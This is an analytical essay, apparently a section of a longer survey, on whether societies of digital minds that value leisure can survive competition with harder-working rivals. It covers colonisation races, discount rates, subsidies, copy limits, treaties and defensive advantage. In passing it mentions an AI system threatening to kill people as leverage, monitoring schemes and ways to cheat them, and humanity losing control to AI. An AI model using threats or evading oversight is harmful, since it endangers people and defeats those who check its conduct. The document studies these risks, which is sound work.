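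Beyond the solar system, ownership might be even harder to settle in advance. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who send small ships, or "seeds", to resource-rich "oases" such as stars. Each seed that arrives safely grows into a colony and sends out more seeds. Whoever reaches an unoccupied oasis first keeps it, since it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim to a distant star against ships travelling near the speed of light.

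Let *G* be the average number of new colonies that each colony founds. At the front of the expansion, the winning strategy has the highest average speed over a generation that still keeps *G* at 1 or above. If *G* were above 1, some colonists could trade descendants for speed and become the new front. So *G* falls to 1, and on average only one of the seeds that a colony launches survives to found another colony.

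This leaves nothing for leisure. If colonists at the front diverted 1 per cent of the resources they would have spent on seeds, *G* would fall to 0.99, and after 1,000 generations they would have about 4 descendants for every 100,000 they would otherwise have had. They could maintain their numbers by travelling more slowly, but then they would fall behind the front. Hanson compares the expansion to a wildfire that burns whatever catches easily and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

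The comparison suggests enormous waste, but Hanson does not estimate what fraction of the available resources the race would consume. Using more resources to go faster may bring little benefit, because going from 99 to 99.9 per cent of the speed of light takes about three and a half times as much energy but makes a ship less than 1 per cent faster. If ships could cross most of a galaxy in one or two journeys, selection would also have too few generations to have much effect. Shulman has argued separately that a civilisation that wants happy lives could expand almost as fast as one that wants only to expand.

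Colonists could still waste resources by sending more ships instead of faster ones. Suppose two societies each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, and each wins a share of it equal to its share of their combined spending. If both try to end up with as much as possible, each spends half of what it owns, wins half of the second galaxy and finishes with three quarters of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split the second galaxy equally without competing, each would have finished with a whole galaxy. If one society spends only a tenth of what it owns because it prefers to use the rest for leisure, its rival does best to spend about a third, and the leisured society gets 22 per cent of the second galaxy.

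Colonists might have more leisure once the frontier has moved past them. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, expects colonists at the frontier to devote very little to luxuries, but he thinks that even a moderately developed colony could defend itself with far fewer resources than an attacker would need to conquer it. Some colonists might stay behind when the colony sent out seeds to settle new places. As long as this used only a tiny fraction of the colony's resources, competition at the frontier would hardly select against it. Those who stayed could fill the surrounding region and live largely as they liked, so most of the settled universe might eventually belong to people who no longer competed to expand the frontier.

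These people would still be descendants of the fastest colonists, and Hanson thinks their way of life would depend on whatever tendencies their ancestors happened to have. A society that wanted leisure to survive among them would have to act before the first colonists got out of reach. Later, better ships can overtake colonists who break the rules only while the home system is still growing quickly. Hanson gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years.

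## Preferences: working first and enjoying later

Colonists who set aside resources for leisure during Hanson's race fall behind. But a society that loved leisure could race as hard as any other and rest after the race ended. This is the strongest reply to the competitive argument because, even if work and investment win the race, the winners may still want other things.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

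Shulman made this case in 2012 by imagining two civilisations that begin to colonise an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly the maximum speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then spend resources on welfare.

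The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry instructions about what to do after the expansion. A self-replicating probe already needs an AI, star charts and a huge engineering library, so Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might add a billionth to its stored data. Since data makes up little of a probe's mass, the instructions might slow it by only a trillionth. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light years behind, or about four days at close to the speed of light. Meteorite impacts and uneven gaps between stars would matter far more.

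If the universe offered unlimited room, even a trillionth would eventually decide the race. But distant galaxies are receding, so only those within a few billion light years are reachable. Shulman also thought the Eudaimonians could avoid most of the waste Hanson feared. Early on, they might burn whole solar systems for a little more speed, because it could win them many more galaxies. As unclaimed space ran out, they would gain less from speed and have no reason to burn the last galaxies they reached.

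Hanson largely agreed in a comment under the post, provided that the Eudaimonians started with a large part of the frontier and waited until their resources could no longer affect the race. He added that this would require "a lot of foresight and self-control". Another reader replied that it should be easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human who had it.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers a more general version of the same idea. Suppose people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an AI system with other goals controls the rest. If people can copy whatever the AI does to gain influence, they can expect to end up with about 99 per cent of the future's resources. The influence has to be flexible, so that its owners can decide later how to use it. In Carlsmith's illustration, a utilitarian competes with an AI that wants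 paperclips. Both gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they finally make.

A leisured society that copies a harder-working rival's strategy mainly has to save more. It can keep pace by reinvesting more of its output, and postponing leisure is the extreme form of this. But few people want all their leisure in the distant future. Christiano suggests counting only people's preferences about the long term. If people care about the long term less than an AI does, the AI gets a one-time advantage, after which the two sides compete equally. Wei Dai objected in the discussion under the essay that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the future's potential value.

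### What patience is worth

Economists measure impatience with a discount rate. A society with a discount rate of 4 per cent values a benefit next year about 4 per cent less than the same benefit now. If its preferences are logarithmic, every doubling of its consumption adds the same amount to its welfare. Such a society does best to spend a fixed share of its wealth each year, equal to its discount rate, and reinvest the rest.

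As an illustration, take two societies that start with equal wealth and earn the same return, but have discount rates of 2 and 4 per cent. The patient society's wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster, whatever the return is. The ratio between them reaches 99 to 1 after ln(99)/0.02, or about 230 years. The return determines how rich each society is by then. (Growth is compounded continuously.)

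| Return on wealth | Patient society's growth | Impatient society's growth | Patient society's wealth after 230 years | Impatient society's wealth after 230 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | −2% | Unchanged | A hundredth of its starting level |
| 3% | 1% | −1% | 10 times | A tenth of its starting level |
| 5% | 3% | 1% | 1,000 times | 10 times |
| 10% | 8% | 6% | 100 million times | 1 million times |

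The impatient society's share of wealth is 1 per cent in every row. With a return of 5 per cent, it has a smaller share than before but is ten times as rich, while with a return of 2 per cent, its wealth is shrinking towards zero.

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, gives the classic reason to expect the 2 per cent row. His model assumes that households have fixed discount rates, know the future and cannot borrow against their wages, and that each extra unit of capital adds less output than the last. The most patient household keeps saving until the return on capital falls to its own discount rate. At that return, the other households prefer to spend their capital, so the most patient household eventually owns all of it. The others then live on wages, which a society whose minds never worked would not have.

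If the return stays constant, as in the AK model, others besides the most patient can prosper. Takashi Hayashi explains that a constant return generally divides households into those whose wealth grows without limit and those whose wealth shrinks to nothing or to a subsistence level. An impatient society prospers as long as its discount rate is below the return. It could therefore grow rich while digital labour drove rapid growth, then lose its wealth once natural resources became scarce and the return fell below its discount rate.

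These results assume that patience never changes. If the impatient society in the example adopted its rival's discount rate after 35 years, it would have half its rival's wealth from then on. New arrivals can also change the outcome. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, by Bouché and Pakhnin, studies an economy that people keep joining with no wealth of their own, as copies of digital workers might. Depending on the conditions, either the most patient people own all the capital or less patient people keep some. But people who arrive with nothing have to save out of their wages, which would be hard if wages barely covered the cost of hardware.

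Good judgement can make up for some impatience. Blume and Easley (2006) prove in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that discount rates and beliefs entirely determine who survives in a complete market, where people can insure against or bet on every possible event. In *The Market Organism*, a draft from the same year, they give each trader a score that falls with impatience and with the distance between the trader's beliefs and the truth. Any trader with less than the highest score eventually vanishes.

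Suppose the two societies bet against each other once a year on an event that has a 50 per cent chance of happening. The impatient society knows this, but the patient one thinks the chance is 60 per cent. By Blume and Easley's formula, the patient society loses slightly more from its mistake than it gains from its extra patience, so it vanishes. *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* (Majumdar, 2026) shows that an investor who is too optimistic in some years and too pessimistic in others still loses everything in the long run, unless the errors fade quickly enough.

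Blume and Easley's result can fail if people cannot trade on every event. *The Market Organism* also assumes an upper limit on total resources and warns that its conclusions may not hold if resources grow too quickly, which is an important exception for digital minds. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) finds that a growing economy favours agents who are less averse to risk. In standard models, the same parameter describes both aversion to risk and how quickly people tire of extra consumption, so growth also favours those who tire of it more slowly.

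A small difference in how quickly societies tire of consumption can outweigh a large difference in patience. Under logarithmic preferences, doubling consumption reduces the value of one more unit by 50 per cent. Suppose this holds for the impatient society, but the value falls by 53 per cent for the patient one. (This corresponds to an exponent of 1.1 instead of 1, and wealth grows at the return minus the discount rate, all divided by the exponent.) With a return of 5 per cent, the patient society grows faster, by 2.7 per cent a year against 1 per cent. With a return of 24 per cent, both grow by 20 per cent. With a return of 44 per cent, the impatient society grows by 40 per cent and the patient one by 38 per cent.

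The Eudaimonians would do well by this standard. If they wanted as many happy lives as possible, and valued the billionth as much as the first, they would give up one life now for two next year. A society that wanted only a comfortable retirement for its existing members would have little reason to keep saving once it could afford one. It would lose most of its share of the world's wealth, though its members might not mind.

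Fast growth also leaves less time for differences in patience to matter. If the return is 40 per cent, a patient society with logarithmic preferences can complete the 44 doublings between humanity's present energy use and the Sun's total output in about 80 years, when it will be only five times as rich as its impatient rival. If the return is 5 per cent, the same expansion takes about 1,000 years, and the patient society ends up almost 700 million times as rich as its rival.

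This assumes that both societies discount the future by calendar time. If digital minds discounted by their own experience, a mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human and discounted at 2 per cent a subjective year would discount at 2,000 per cent a calendar year. Hardly any investment would return enough to make it save. A digital retiree that ran at a thousandth of human speed would discount at 0.002 per cent a calendar year. Slow, idle minds might therefore be the most patient investors, while the fast minds that worked for them might spend everything they earned.

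Patience can also spread within a society. Suppose the leisured society starts with the same wealth as its rival, and members who discount at the rival's 2 per cent own a tenth of that wealth, while the rest discount at 4 per cent. The leisured society's share of the two societies' combined wealth then falls from half towards 9 per cent, instead of towards zero. This is Christiano's one-time disadvantage, and it is large. After 230 years, the patient members own more than nine tenths of their society's wealth, so the society may no longer be very leisured.

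Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, apply similar reasoning to an economy that has automated all work. They expect the world to end up belonging to those who start richest, save most, take risks in the way that maximises long-run growth, and can bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. A family that squanders its fortune today can earn another by working, but after full automation it could probably never catch up. If one of two equally rich societies spent half its wealth on a single festival, its share of their combined wealth would fall from a half to a third, and would stay there if both then saved at the same rate.

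Trammell and Patel suggest that governments could counter this by requiring everyone to spend a minimum share of their wealth. American foundations already have to spend 5 per cent a year, though such a low minimum would hardly matter if returns were many times higher. A high enough minimum would force patient societies to enjoy some of their wealth now, reducing their advantage over impatient ones.

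### Rivals with other values

A patient society can still lose to a rival whose strategy it cannot or will not copy. Carlsmith thinks people often confuse this problem with contests that leave all the competitors worse off than necessary. For example, two societies might work without rest only because each fears the other. If both gave a fifth of their hardware to leisure, neither would gain on the other, so both would benefit from agreeing to do this. Carlsmith is optimistic that societies can avoid many of the losses from such contests by coordinating, since nobody wants them and future technology may make promises more credible.

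Locusts would have no reason to agree to a slower race, because they value the race itself. In Carlsmith's example, they burn each new galaxy they reach to travel perhaps 1 per cent faster to the next one. An AI that wanted paperclips would rather turn the galaxy into paperclips, so it might accept a slower race. The Eudaimonians could burn their own galaxies to keep up, but they would be destroying what they had come for.

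Carlsmith does not know how much the Locusts would gain by this, because it depends on the physics of space travel. Extra energy adds little speed near the speed of light, which favours Shulman's argument. It also matters whether settlers can defend a galaxy with few resources. If they cannot, the Eudaimonians would have to match the weapons of a rival that enjoyed building them, and could never negotiate an end to the arms race. One reader of Carlsmith's talk estimated that there is about an 80 per cent chance that defence will be easier than attack, and that ignoring the Locusts would therefore lose about 20 per cent of the future's value.

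Nobody today values only expansion, and Carlsmith admits that choosing the rival's values to suit the argument is "a little cheat-sy". But he thinks competition gradually pushes minds towards such values, as they come to want for its own sake what they once wanted only as a means to something else. A mind that had come to value growth for its own sake would have an advantage over one that worked only to enjoy the results later, even if it was not a complete Locust. Carlsmith also doubts that a world of Locusts would be mindless, since they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships. He leaves open whether consciousness comes with that kind of intelligence.

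Moral limits can handicap a society even when its rival has ordinary goals. The rival may be willing to lie, steal or use workers who suffer. It may also threaten things that the leisured society wants to protect. For example, an AI system could threaten to kill people, who might have nothing comparable to threaten in return. A society with millions of minds at leisure on its servers would also be vulnerable to such threats from a rival that had only factories.

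A decent society could observe some of these limits and still keep up with a rival. Suppose, to invent a figure, that miserable workers produced 5 per cent more output per machine than any workers the decent society would employ. If the rival used them and reinvested half its output, the decent society could keep up by reinvesting about 53 per cent of its own. It could not keep up if the rival reinvested everything. Refusing to threaten or deceive might be a much greater disadvantage, because a single successful threat could take away everything a society had saved.

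Caution also puts a society at a disadvantage. If hardware doubles every year, a society that spends six months deciding whether to compete starts with about 30 per cent less hardware than a rival that did not hesitate, and it never catches up if both then grow equally fast.

Value drift makes patience less attractive to anyone who cares how the savings are spent. If a society discounts at 2 per cent a year, and each year there is a 2 per cent chance that its successors will stop caring about leisure, it should save as if its discount rate were about 4 per cent. A rival that did not mind what its successors wanted could save as if its rate were 2 per cent, and would own 99 per cent of their combined wealth after 230 years. Carlsmith adds that such a rival doesn't have to spend resources on keeping its values stable.

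### Whether the leisure would arrive

As long as growth continues, a society that postpones leisure for another year gains more leisure later than it gives up. The Eudaimonians would therefore keep postponing it until growth ended. The accessible galaxies give them a natural stopping point, but societies that share a planet or solar system with rivals might never agree that the competition was over.

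Once the society stopped waiting, it would spend more than its rivals and start to lose its share, like any other impatient society. Its years of work would have given it a larger starting share but would not prevent later dilution. The exception is a world where nobody can grow any more. Suppose each machine can still build one new machine a year, and a tenth of machines wear out each year. A society could then use a tenth of its hardware to replace worn-out machines and the rest for leisure forever. A rival that saved more would have nowhere to put its savings unless it bought or seized what the leisured society owned. To keep its share, the leisured society would therefore need secure property and enough restraint never to sell it.

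A society that planned to work first and enjoy itself later would also have to keep enjoyment as its goal. The commitments that Trammell and Patel expect to win are commitments to keep saving, such as trusts whose beneficiaries cannot spend the money quickly. This society would instead need a commitment that required its heirs to stop saving at some point. By then, its most influential members would be those who had saved longest and most willingly, and they might have the least desire to stop.

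Shulman's probes could avoid this in two ways. They could carry exact instructions for what to build in the end, or they could be told to obey later orders sent out behind the frontier. Exact instructions would resist drift, but they would commit distant descendants to today's ideas of a good life, which one reader of the post found bizarre. Later orders would leave room to learn, but the senders might have changed their minds about leisure by then.

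### Whether the work would be acceptable

Even if the leisure arrived, the minds that had earned it might not get to enjoy it. If hardware doubled once a year, 44 doublings would take 44 years, which workers running a thousand times faster than humans would experience as 44,000 years of labour. Hanson's emulations stay competitive for only a few subjective centuries, so many generations would have to work and retire before the leisure began.

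The society could instead pause the people who wanted leisure and restore them at the end. If each saved mind had a 1 per cent chance of being lost each year, about 64 per cent would survive for 44 years. A civilisation that wanted to create as many happy lives as possible might think the risk well worth taking. Someone who just wanted to go on living with their friends would gain little from trillions of times as much hardware, and might reasonably prefer to start now.

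Somebody or something would still have to do the work. Carlsmith gives the example of parents who hire a security guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children benefit. If AI systems without minds could do all the work, a society might race for decades without making anybody work. But if the best workers were conscious, whether the race was acceptable would depend largely on whether they enjoyed the work.

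Readers of Shulman's post worried that the probes might suffer during the expansion. He replied that the probes would consist mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation. He thought that even if their control systems had terrible experiences, the resources devoted to happy lives afterwards would be so much greater that his conclusion would hardly change.

Steady growth makes the totals similarly lopsided for an economy of working minds. If the number of minds doubles every year, most of the work takes place near the end of the expansion. All the work done during the expansion equals what the final population could do in about 17 months. If that population then spent 1,000 years at leisure, work would make up only about 0.14 per cent of the minds' total experienced time. That might satisfy someone who adds up happiness across everyone, but it would be no comfort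 to the workers, whose entire lives could fall within the expansion.

### Too much play

In *Work, Play Extremes*, Hanson says he fears a future that is mostly play more than one that is mostly work. He imagines people so absorbed in music, games, virtual reality and drugs that they stop investing, have too few children and neglect even the systems they inherited, until humanity shrinks and disappears. A mostly-work future would give up a lot of fun, but it would keep building. If it later turned to play, more people would be alive to enjoy themselves during the decline.

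A tenth of the hardware could be enough to replace whatever wears out, so arithmetic alone does not make this decline inevitable. Hanson worries that people who enjoyed themselves enough would not keep even that tenth at work. Automated maintenance would help, especially if AI systems with no interest in play did it, but somebody would still have to notice when it failed and care enough to repair it.

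Hanson thinks the desire for status gives society some protection against working too little, which is the more dangerous extreme. Competition for status looks wasteful, because one person's gain is another's loss, and it probably makes people work too hard. But he believes people can win status more reliably through work than through play. Such competition would help a society get through a long working phase, though it would also make the work harder to give up, since anyone who retired early would lose the admiration of those still working. If machines did all the useful work, people would have to compete for status at something else, perhaps games.

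## Institutions that could protect less productive arrangements

A society that wants leisure now, or cannot outsave its rivals, needs a way to restrain those rivals or live safely beside them. Assadi names three conditions that could make this possible. A world government could ban a practice that gives its users an advantage but almost nobody wants. Separate states could agree to avoid such a practice and enforce the agreement among themselves. Defence could also become so much easier than attack that each society could ignore its neighbours. None of these would guarantee that people used their freedom well, but if all three are absent, Assadi sees no way to stop competition from determining the future.

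National governments already restrain competition within their borders, and their methods give some idea of what a wider authority would have to do.

### Taxes and subsidies within one country

Bostrom considers two ways to protect eudaemonic agents, minds that do enjoyable things for their own sake. The first is to prevent any other kind of mind from arising. He rejects this as a main strategy because some people already have the preferences it would have to exclude, and because preventing every later change of character might require a static society that banned personal experiments. The second is to change the rules so that eudaemonic agents can earn enough to survive.

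He thinks taxes would serve that purpose better than a ban. Outsourcing, as in his story of the Mindless Outsourcers, is often the cheapest way to get a job done, so a ban would greatly reduce output. A tax would let outsourcing continue where it brought the greatest returns, and the revenue could subsidise minds that stayed whole. A government could treat work without rest in the same way. It would not have to tax every system that never plays, since robots without minds might increase the leisured population's wealth even while reducing its share of the world's total.

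Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would protect enjoyable lives without a subsidy, even though anyone who values leisure can buy it. One is that property may be insecure. Powerful minds with no interest in leisure could seize others' property in a coup, or persuade governments to pass laws in their favour. Leisured minds could steal too, but they would be less productive, so he expects them to lose more than they gained. Another reason is that leisured minds may stop caring about leisure. He suggests a "safety pact" against this, in which an emulation that plans to alter itself first makes a copy and gives the copy the power to reverse the alteration.

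The remaining reason is that the survival of enjoyable lives may be a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it. Suppose a million people would each pay $10 to ensure that such lives still existed in the distant future, and a conservation fund could achieve this for $5 million. Together they value the result at twice its cost. But if each dollar buys an equal part of the result, someone who gives $5 gets only a thousandth of a cent's worth of benefit from their own gift, so everyone waits for others to pay and the fund fails.

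This free-rider problem matters to people who want others to have enjoyable lives long after they themselves are gone, but it does not stop minds from buying leisure for themselves. Insecure property is more dangerous, because an idle mind that loses its savings has no wages to fall back on.

Someone also has to fund a subsidy. Suppose a country's two halves own equal amounts of hardware. One half works all the time and the other has an idle share of *u*. Both reinvest the same fraction of their output, and depreciation is negligible, so the growth formula gives rates of *sA* and *sA*(1 − *u*). If the government takes a fraction *u*/2 of the working half's reinvestment and gives it to the leisured half to invest, the working half's growth rate falls to *sA*(1 − *u*/2). The leisured half's rises to *sA*(1 − *u*) + *sAu*/2, which also equals *sA*(1 − *u*/2).

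With *sA* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.2, the working half would have grown by 50 per cent a year and the other half by 40, and the transfer makes both grow by 45. It does not reduce the country's total investment at first. But without it, the working half would gradually come to own almost everything, and the country's growth rate would rise towards 50 per cent. With the transfer, the rate stays at 45 per cent, a tenth below that of a foreign rival whose minds all work.

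The government could tax the working half's consumption instead. If each machine can build one new machine a year and the working half consumes half its output, a 20 per cent consumption tax would raise enough for both halves to grow by 50 per cent. The table compares these policies after 92 years, assuming the rival started with as much hardware as the whole country and also reinvests half its output.

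| Policy | Country's hardware as a share of the rival's | Leisured half's hardware as a share of the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 50% | 0.005% |
| 10% tax on the working half's reinvestment | 1% | 0.5% |
| 20% tax on the working half's consumption | 100% | 50% |

The tax on reinvestment makes the leisured half 100 times richer than it would have been without help, but leaves the country as a whole with a hundredth of its rival's hardware. This problem underlies Bostrom's view that a local power cannot control selection for long. The consumption tax avoids the problem as long as the rival consumes half its own output, but it would not be enough against a rival that reinvested everything. Bostrom's conclusion is therefore much stronger for a world with at least one power devoted to growth than for a world of ordinary consumers.

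### Limits on copying and rights to property

Subsidies for digital minds would also require limits on copying. Bostrom points out that a government would soon go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew, if it guaranteed every emulation a minimum income and let emulations copy themselves freely. Suppose it started with a million claimants and just enough money to support them. If its budget grew by 50 per cent a year and the number of claimants doubled every month, after a year it could support 1.5 million minds but would have 4.1 billion claimants.

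A shortage of hardware may not limit the number of digital minds soon enough to protect less productive arrangements. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) gives median estimates in the low billions by 2050 and finds that computing capacity is unlikely to be the constraint at that scale. These estimates are speculative, and their ranges span several orders of magnitude. According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), governments could instead ban the production of digital minds, cap the number produced in a given period, or require monitoring. If larger populations cost more to monitor, monitoring might slow growth only once the population was already large.

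*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes how such a limit might work for AI agents. Each agent and its copies form a group under one legally responsible person. Software called a legal interlock checks every act of copying against a policy before it happens, because agents copy themselves too quickly for anyone to approve each copy. The interlock does not pass on an unregistered copy's dealings, and the responsible person can be liable for whatever that copy does. If a group refers too many problems to that person, the interlock can suspend further copying until the person has reviewed them. Unregistered copies could still deal with one another, though they would get less from everyone else. A country that did not require interlocks could also copy as many workers as it wanted.

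Under the proposal, copies are shut down once they complete their task, which would be hard to defend if they were persons. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) suggests that AI persons would have a basic right to continue existing. This might include a right to the energy they need, though the paper does not necessarily endorse that addition. If it did, each new person would have a lasting claim on hardware and power. A society that respected the right to continue existing could not delete surplus people, so it would have a strong reason to control copying in advance. Shulman and Bostrom similarly recommend planning ahead which kinds of digital minds to create.

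Minds that live on savings also need the law to recognise them as owners. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues there is a case for giving digital people rights to hold property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them. But it warns that some rights could make it easier for digital people to take over, by giving them more legitimate power. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* discusses American laws that stop judges from recognising AI systems as persons. Under such laws, an idle digital mind could not own the capital that paid for its hardware, and its survival would depend on the goodwill of a human owner or trustee.

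### World government

A government with a monopoly on force throughout human civilisation could apply these policies without fear of a foreign rival. In the earlier example, growth of 45 per cent a year instead of 50 would delay full use of the Sun's energy by only seven years, from 61 years to 68. A world government could also divide up space. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi imagines it granting plots and taking them back from owners who did not pay their taxes. Settlers would then gain nothing by giving up everything else for speed.

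Bostrom's singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a widely shared moral code that included its own means of enforcement. It could leave most of life alone and step in only when something threatened its constitution.

If economies could double within weeks, as Shulman supposes, there might be little time to create such an institution. Suppose a country with 1 per cent of world output doubled its economy every four weeks, while the rest of the world restricted digital labour and hardly grew. The country would produce as much as everyone else combined after about 27 weeks. It might then be able to disarm the others, or its values might spread with its influence. If its economy doubled once a year instead, catching up would take more than six years, which might be long enough to negotiate a common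 rule.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, introduced by Sanders and Casar in September 2026, would impose a national ban on AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The ban would cover most of the digital workers in the growth models. The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop anyone from building such systems elsewhere. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress.

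A world government could form by consent or by conquest. Assadi notes that political units have grown from bands of foragers to states of continental size, but that no state has ever ruled the whole world. International bodies might slowly acquire the power to use force, though at present they mostly rely on weaker incentives. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds trying to build nuclear weapons. A new ideology might also unite the world. Someone who studied the Persian and Byzantine empires in 600 would not have predicted that Islam would soon unite the Middle East and North Africa. Conquest would become more likely if one country's economy pulled far ahead or if it could block its enemies' nuclear missiles.

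The government would then have to last. If it broke up after a million years, selection could still operate for nearly all of the time the Earth remains habitable. AI might make the government more durable. Assadi observes that AI systems need not age or die, could store complicated values without copying errors, and could return to an earlier saved state if their goals drifted. Distance is also a problem because a colony many light years away could break the law long before anyone arrived to enforce it. Bostrom proposes building every colonist with a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, including one requiring them to build all descendants with the same desire. He adds that a singleton could postpone large-scale settlement until it knew how to do this reliably. A government that still had rivals would risk losing out to them if it waited.

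### Agreements between states

States might avoid the same pressures without creating a higher authority. Assadi gives the example of Alanya, a Turkish fishing community that risked overfishing in the 1970s. The fishers limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for their starting places. Each boat then moved to the next spot every day. They needed no police, because a fisher who found someone else in his spot had a reason to object. On a larger scale, countries agreed to restrict the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

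A treaty on leisure would be harder to check than a limit on fishing. Fishers can see each other's boats, but a computer uses about as much electricity to run a mind at leisure as to run one at work. States could more easily verify a limit on how much hardware each of them added in a year. Under that limit, a society that worked without rest would have more goods to consume but could not add hardware faster, so its rivals could rest without losing their share of the world's hardware.

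Even rational governments that want a deal may fail to reach one. Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon to explain two obstacles. One is private information. The United States, for instance, might be unable to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without showing an enemy how to prevent the retaliation. The other is the difficulty of committing to a deal. If two countries agree that one has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, they could split the disputed resources 60 to 40 and avoid fighting. But the stronger country could then use its new resources to demand more, so the weaker one may prefer to fight immediately.

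Unequal growth makes the commitment problem worse for a leisured society. If two societies start at equal size and grow at continuously compounded rates of 50 and 40 per cent a year, the faster one is ten times as large as the slower one after 23 years. As the gap widens, the faster society has less need to keep the promise that the slower one relies on.

Some remedies already exist in rough form. Assadi mentions a proposal that countries deposit money when they sign an environmental treaty and forfeit it if they break the rules. In a fast-growing economy the deposit would have to grow too. At 50 per cent annual growth, a fixed deposit worth a tenth of a year's output would be worth only a thousandth of annual output after about eleven years. He also discusses Bostrom and Shulman's idea of "treaty bots", machines that rivals jointly build to enforce their agreement.

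A contest in 2015 showed how one party might cheat in such a joint project. The organisers asked programmers to write software for checking nuclear warheads during disarmament that looked honest but secretly accepted fakes. The winning entry changed the amount of data the program analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a weapon. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid such problems by showing one another their code. Assadi is doubtful, since systems like today's might understand their own workings no better than people understand their brains.

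Shulman offers a more detailed plan for inspection. If two states that distrust each other were each run by copies of a different trusted mind, they could form joint inspection teams with copies from both sides. The inspectors would run inside open-source software that protected them from tampering. They would observe and test everyone in both states, and each inspector would have its own way to raise an alarm. All messages would be public and too short to hide a code. The states would regularly reset the inspectors to a saved version so that they could not carry military secrets home, which would let each state admit its rival's inspectors without much fear of spying.

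The method depends on minds that accept being reset. Close surveillance could also take a lot of hardware. Shulman imagines that a government might have as many trusted copies as other residents. If these copies ran as fast as the minds they watched, they would use half of all the hardware, far more than the fifth left idle in the earlier examples. Random checks by one inspector for every hundred minds would use about 1 per cent.

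Coordination might also become easier if people wanted less from one another. Assadi reports Ben Garfinkel's argument that wealth makes conflict less attractive because a rich person values each additional dollar less. But digital minds might not share this trait, and those that valued only expansion would always want more.

Some leisured societies could remain secure even if negotiations failed. Bostrom thinks a war over resources would probably involve shifting coalitions that mixed eudaemonic agents with others, rather than setting all the eudaemonic agents against everyone else. If two coalitions held 48 and 46 per cent of the world's military strength, a leisured group with the remaining 6 per cent could decide the outcome and demand protection in return. Bostrom suggests that advanced minds might be able to commit themselves permanently to an alliance, perhaps by letting others inspect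 and control their motives, so that the winners could not abandon their leisured allies after the victory. Leisured groups that were on the losing side or too weak to matter would have no such protection. He regards war as a wasteful and risky way to reach a settlement that people could have made without it.

### Strong defensive advantage

Before long-distance sailing, farmers could not reach remote islands such as the Andamans, so the foragers there did not have to compete with them. A society equally hard to attack could spend as much time on leisure as it liked, without needing anyone else's agreement.

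Nuclear weapons already provide some of this security, even to a country as poor as North Korea. But deterrence works because people don't want to die, and Shulman explains why it might fail against groups of copies that accept deletion. He imagines a state that could completely destroy its enemy but would lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism made up of such copies could run replacements on hardware built from the spoils, and might regard the loss as no worse than its everyday deletions.

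Distance could provide better protection in space. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, an essay whose author disclaims expertise in physics, considers wars between galaxies. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that an invasion fleet's owners can launch it with equipment at home, but the fleet must carry the fuel it needs to slow down on arrival. For example, a ship travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light that expels exhaust at half the speed of light would have to set out with 19 tonnes for every tonne it delivered.

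A missile that only has to hit its target needs no such fuel, so destroying a distant society may be much easier than taking its resources. The most efficient structures for collecting a star's energy might also be too large to dodge missiles. A leisured society could then be safe from robbery but still need a way to deter attacks. Over tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that none can reach another.

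Until then, a fixed advantage in defence may stop being enough. Suppose an attacker has to spend 1,000 times as much as the defender, and the leisured society spends a tenth of its output on defence, paid for by cutting consumption. It is safe until its rival produces 100 times as much. If the two start with equal output, and the leisured society grows at 40 per cent a year and its rival at 50 per cent, compounded continuously, that takes 46 years. Raising the advantage to 10,000 to 1 would add only 23 years.

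The defence can last if growth stops before the rival's lead becomes too large. With an idle share of a fifth and negligible depreciation, the lead reaches about 450 to 1 by the time the rival uses all the Sun's energy, so a defensive advantage of 4,500 to 1 would be enough. With an idle share of 1 per cent, the lead reaches only 1.4 to 1, and an advantage of 14 to 1 would be enough. A defensive advantage therefore protects a society with a small idle share much more reliably than one with a large idle share.

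### How likely is an unchosen future?

Assadi turns his three conditions into a lower bound on the chance of an "evolutionary future", his term for one that competition decides:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of those).

He gives no numbers. If the three probabilities were, for illustration, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the bound would be 0.21, assuming that humanity does not first go extinct or lose control to AI. A 20 per cent chance of one or the other would reduce the bound to about 0.17.

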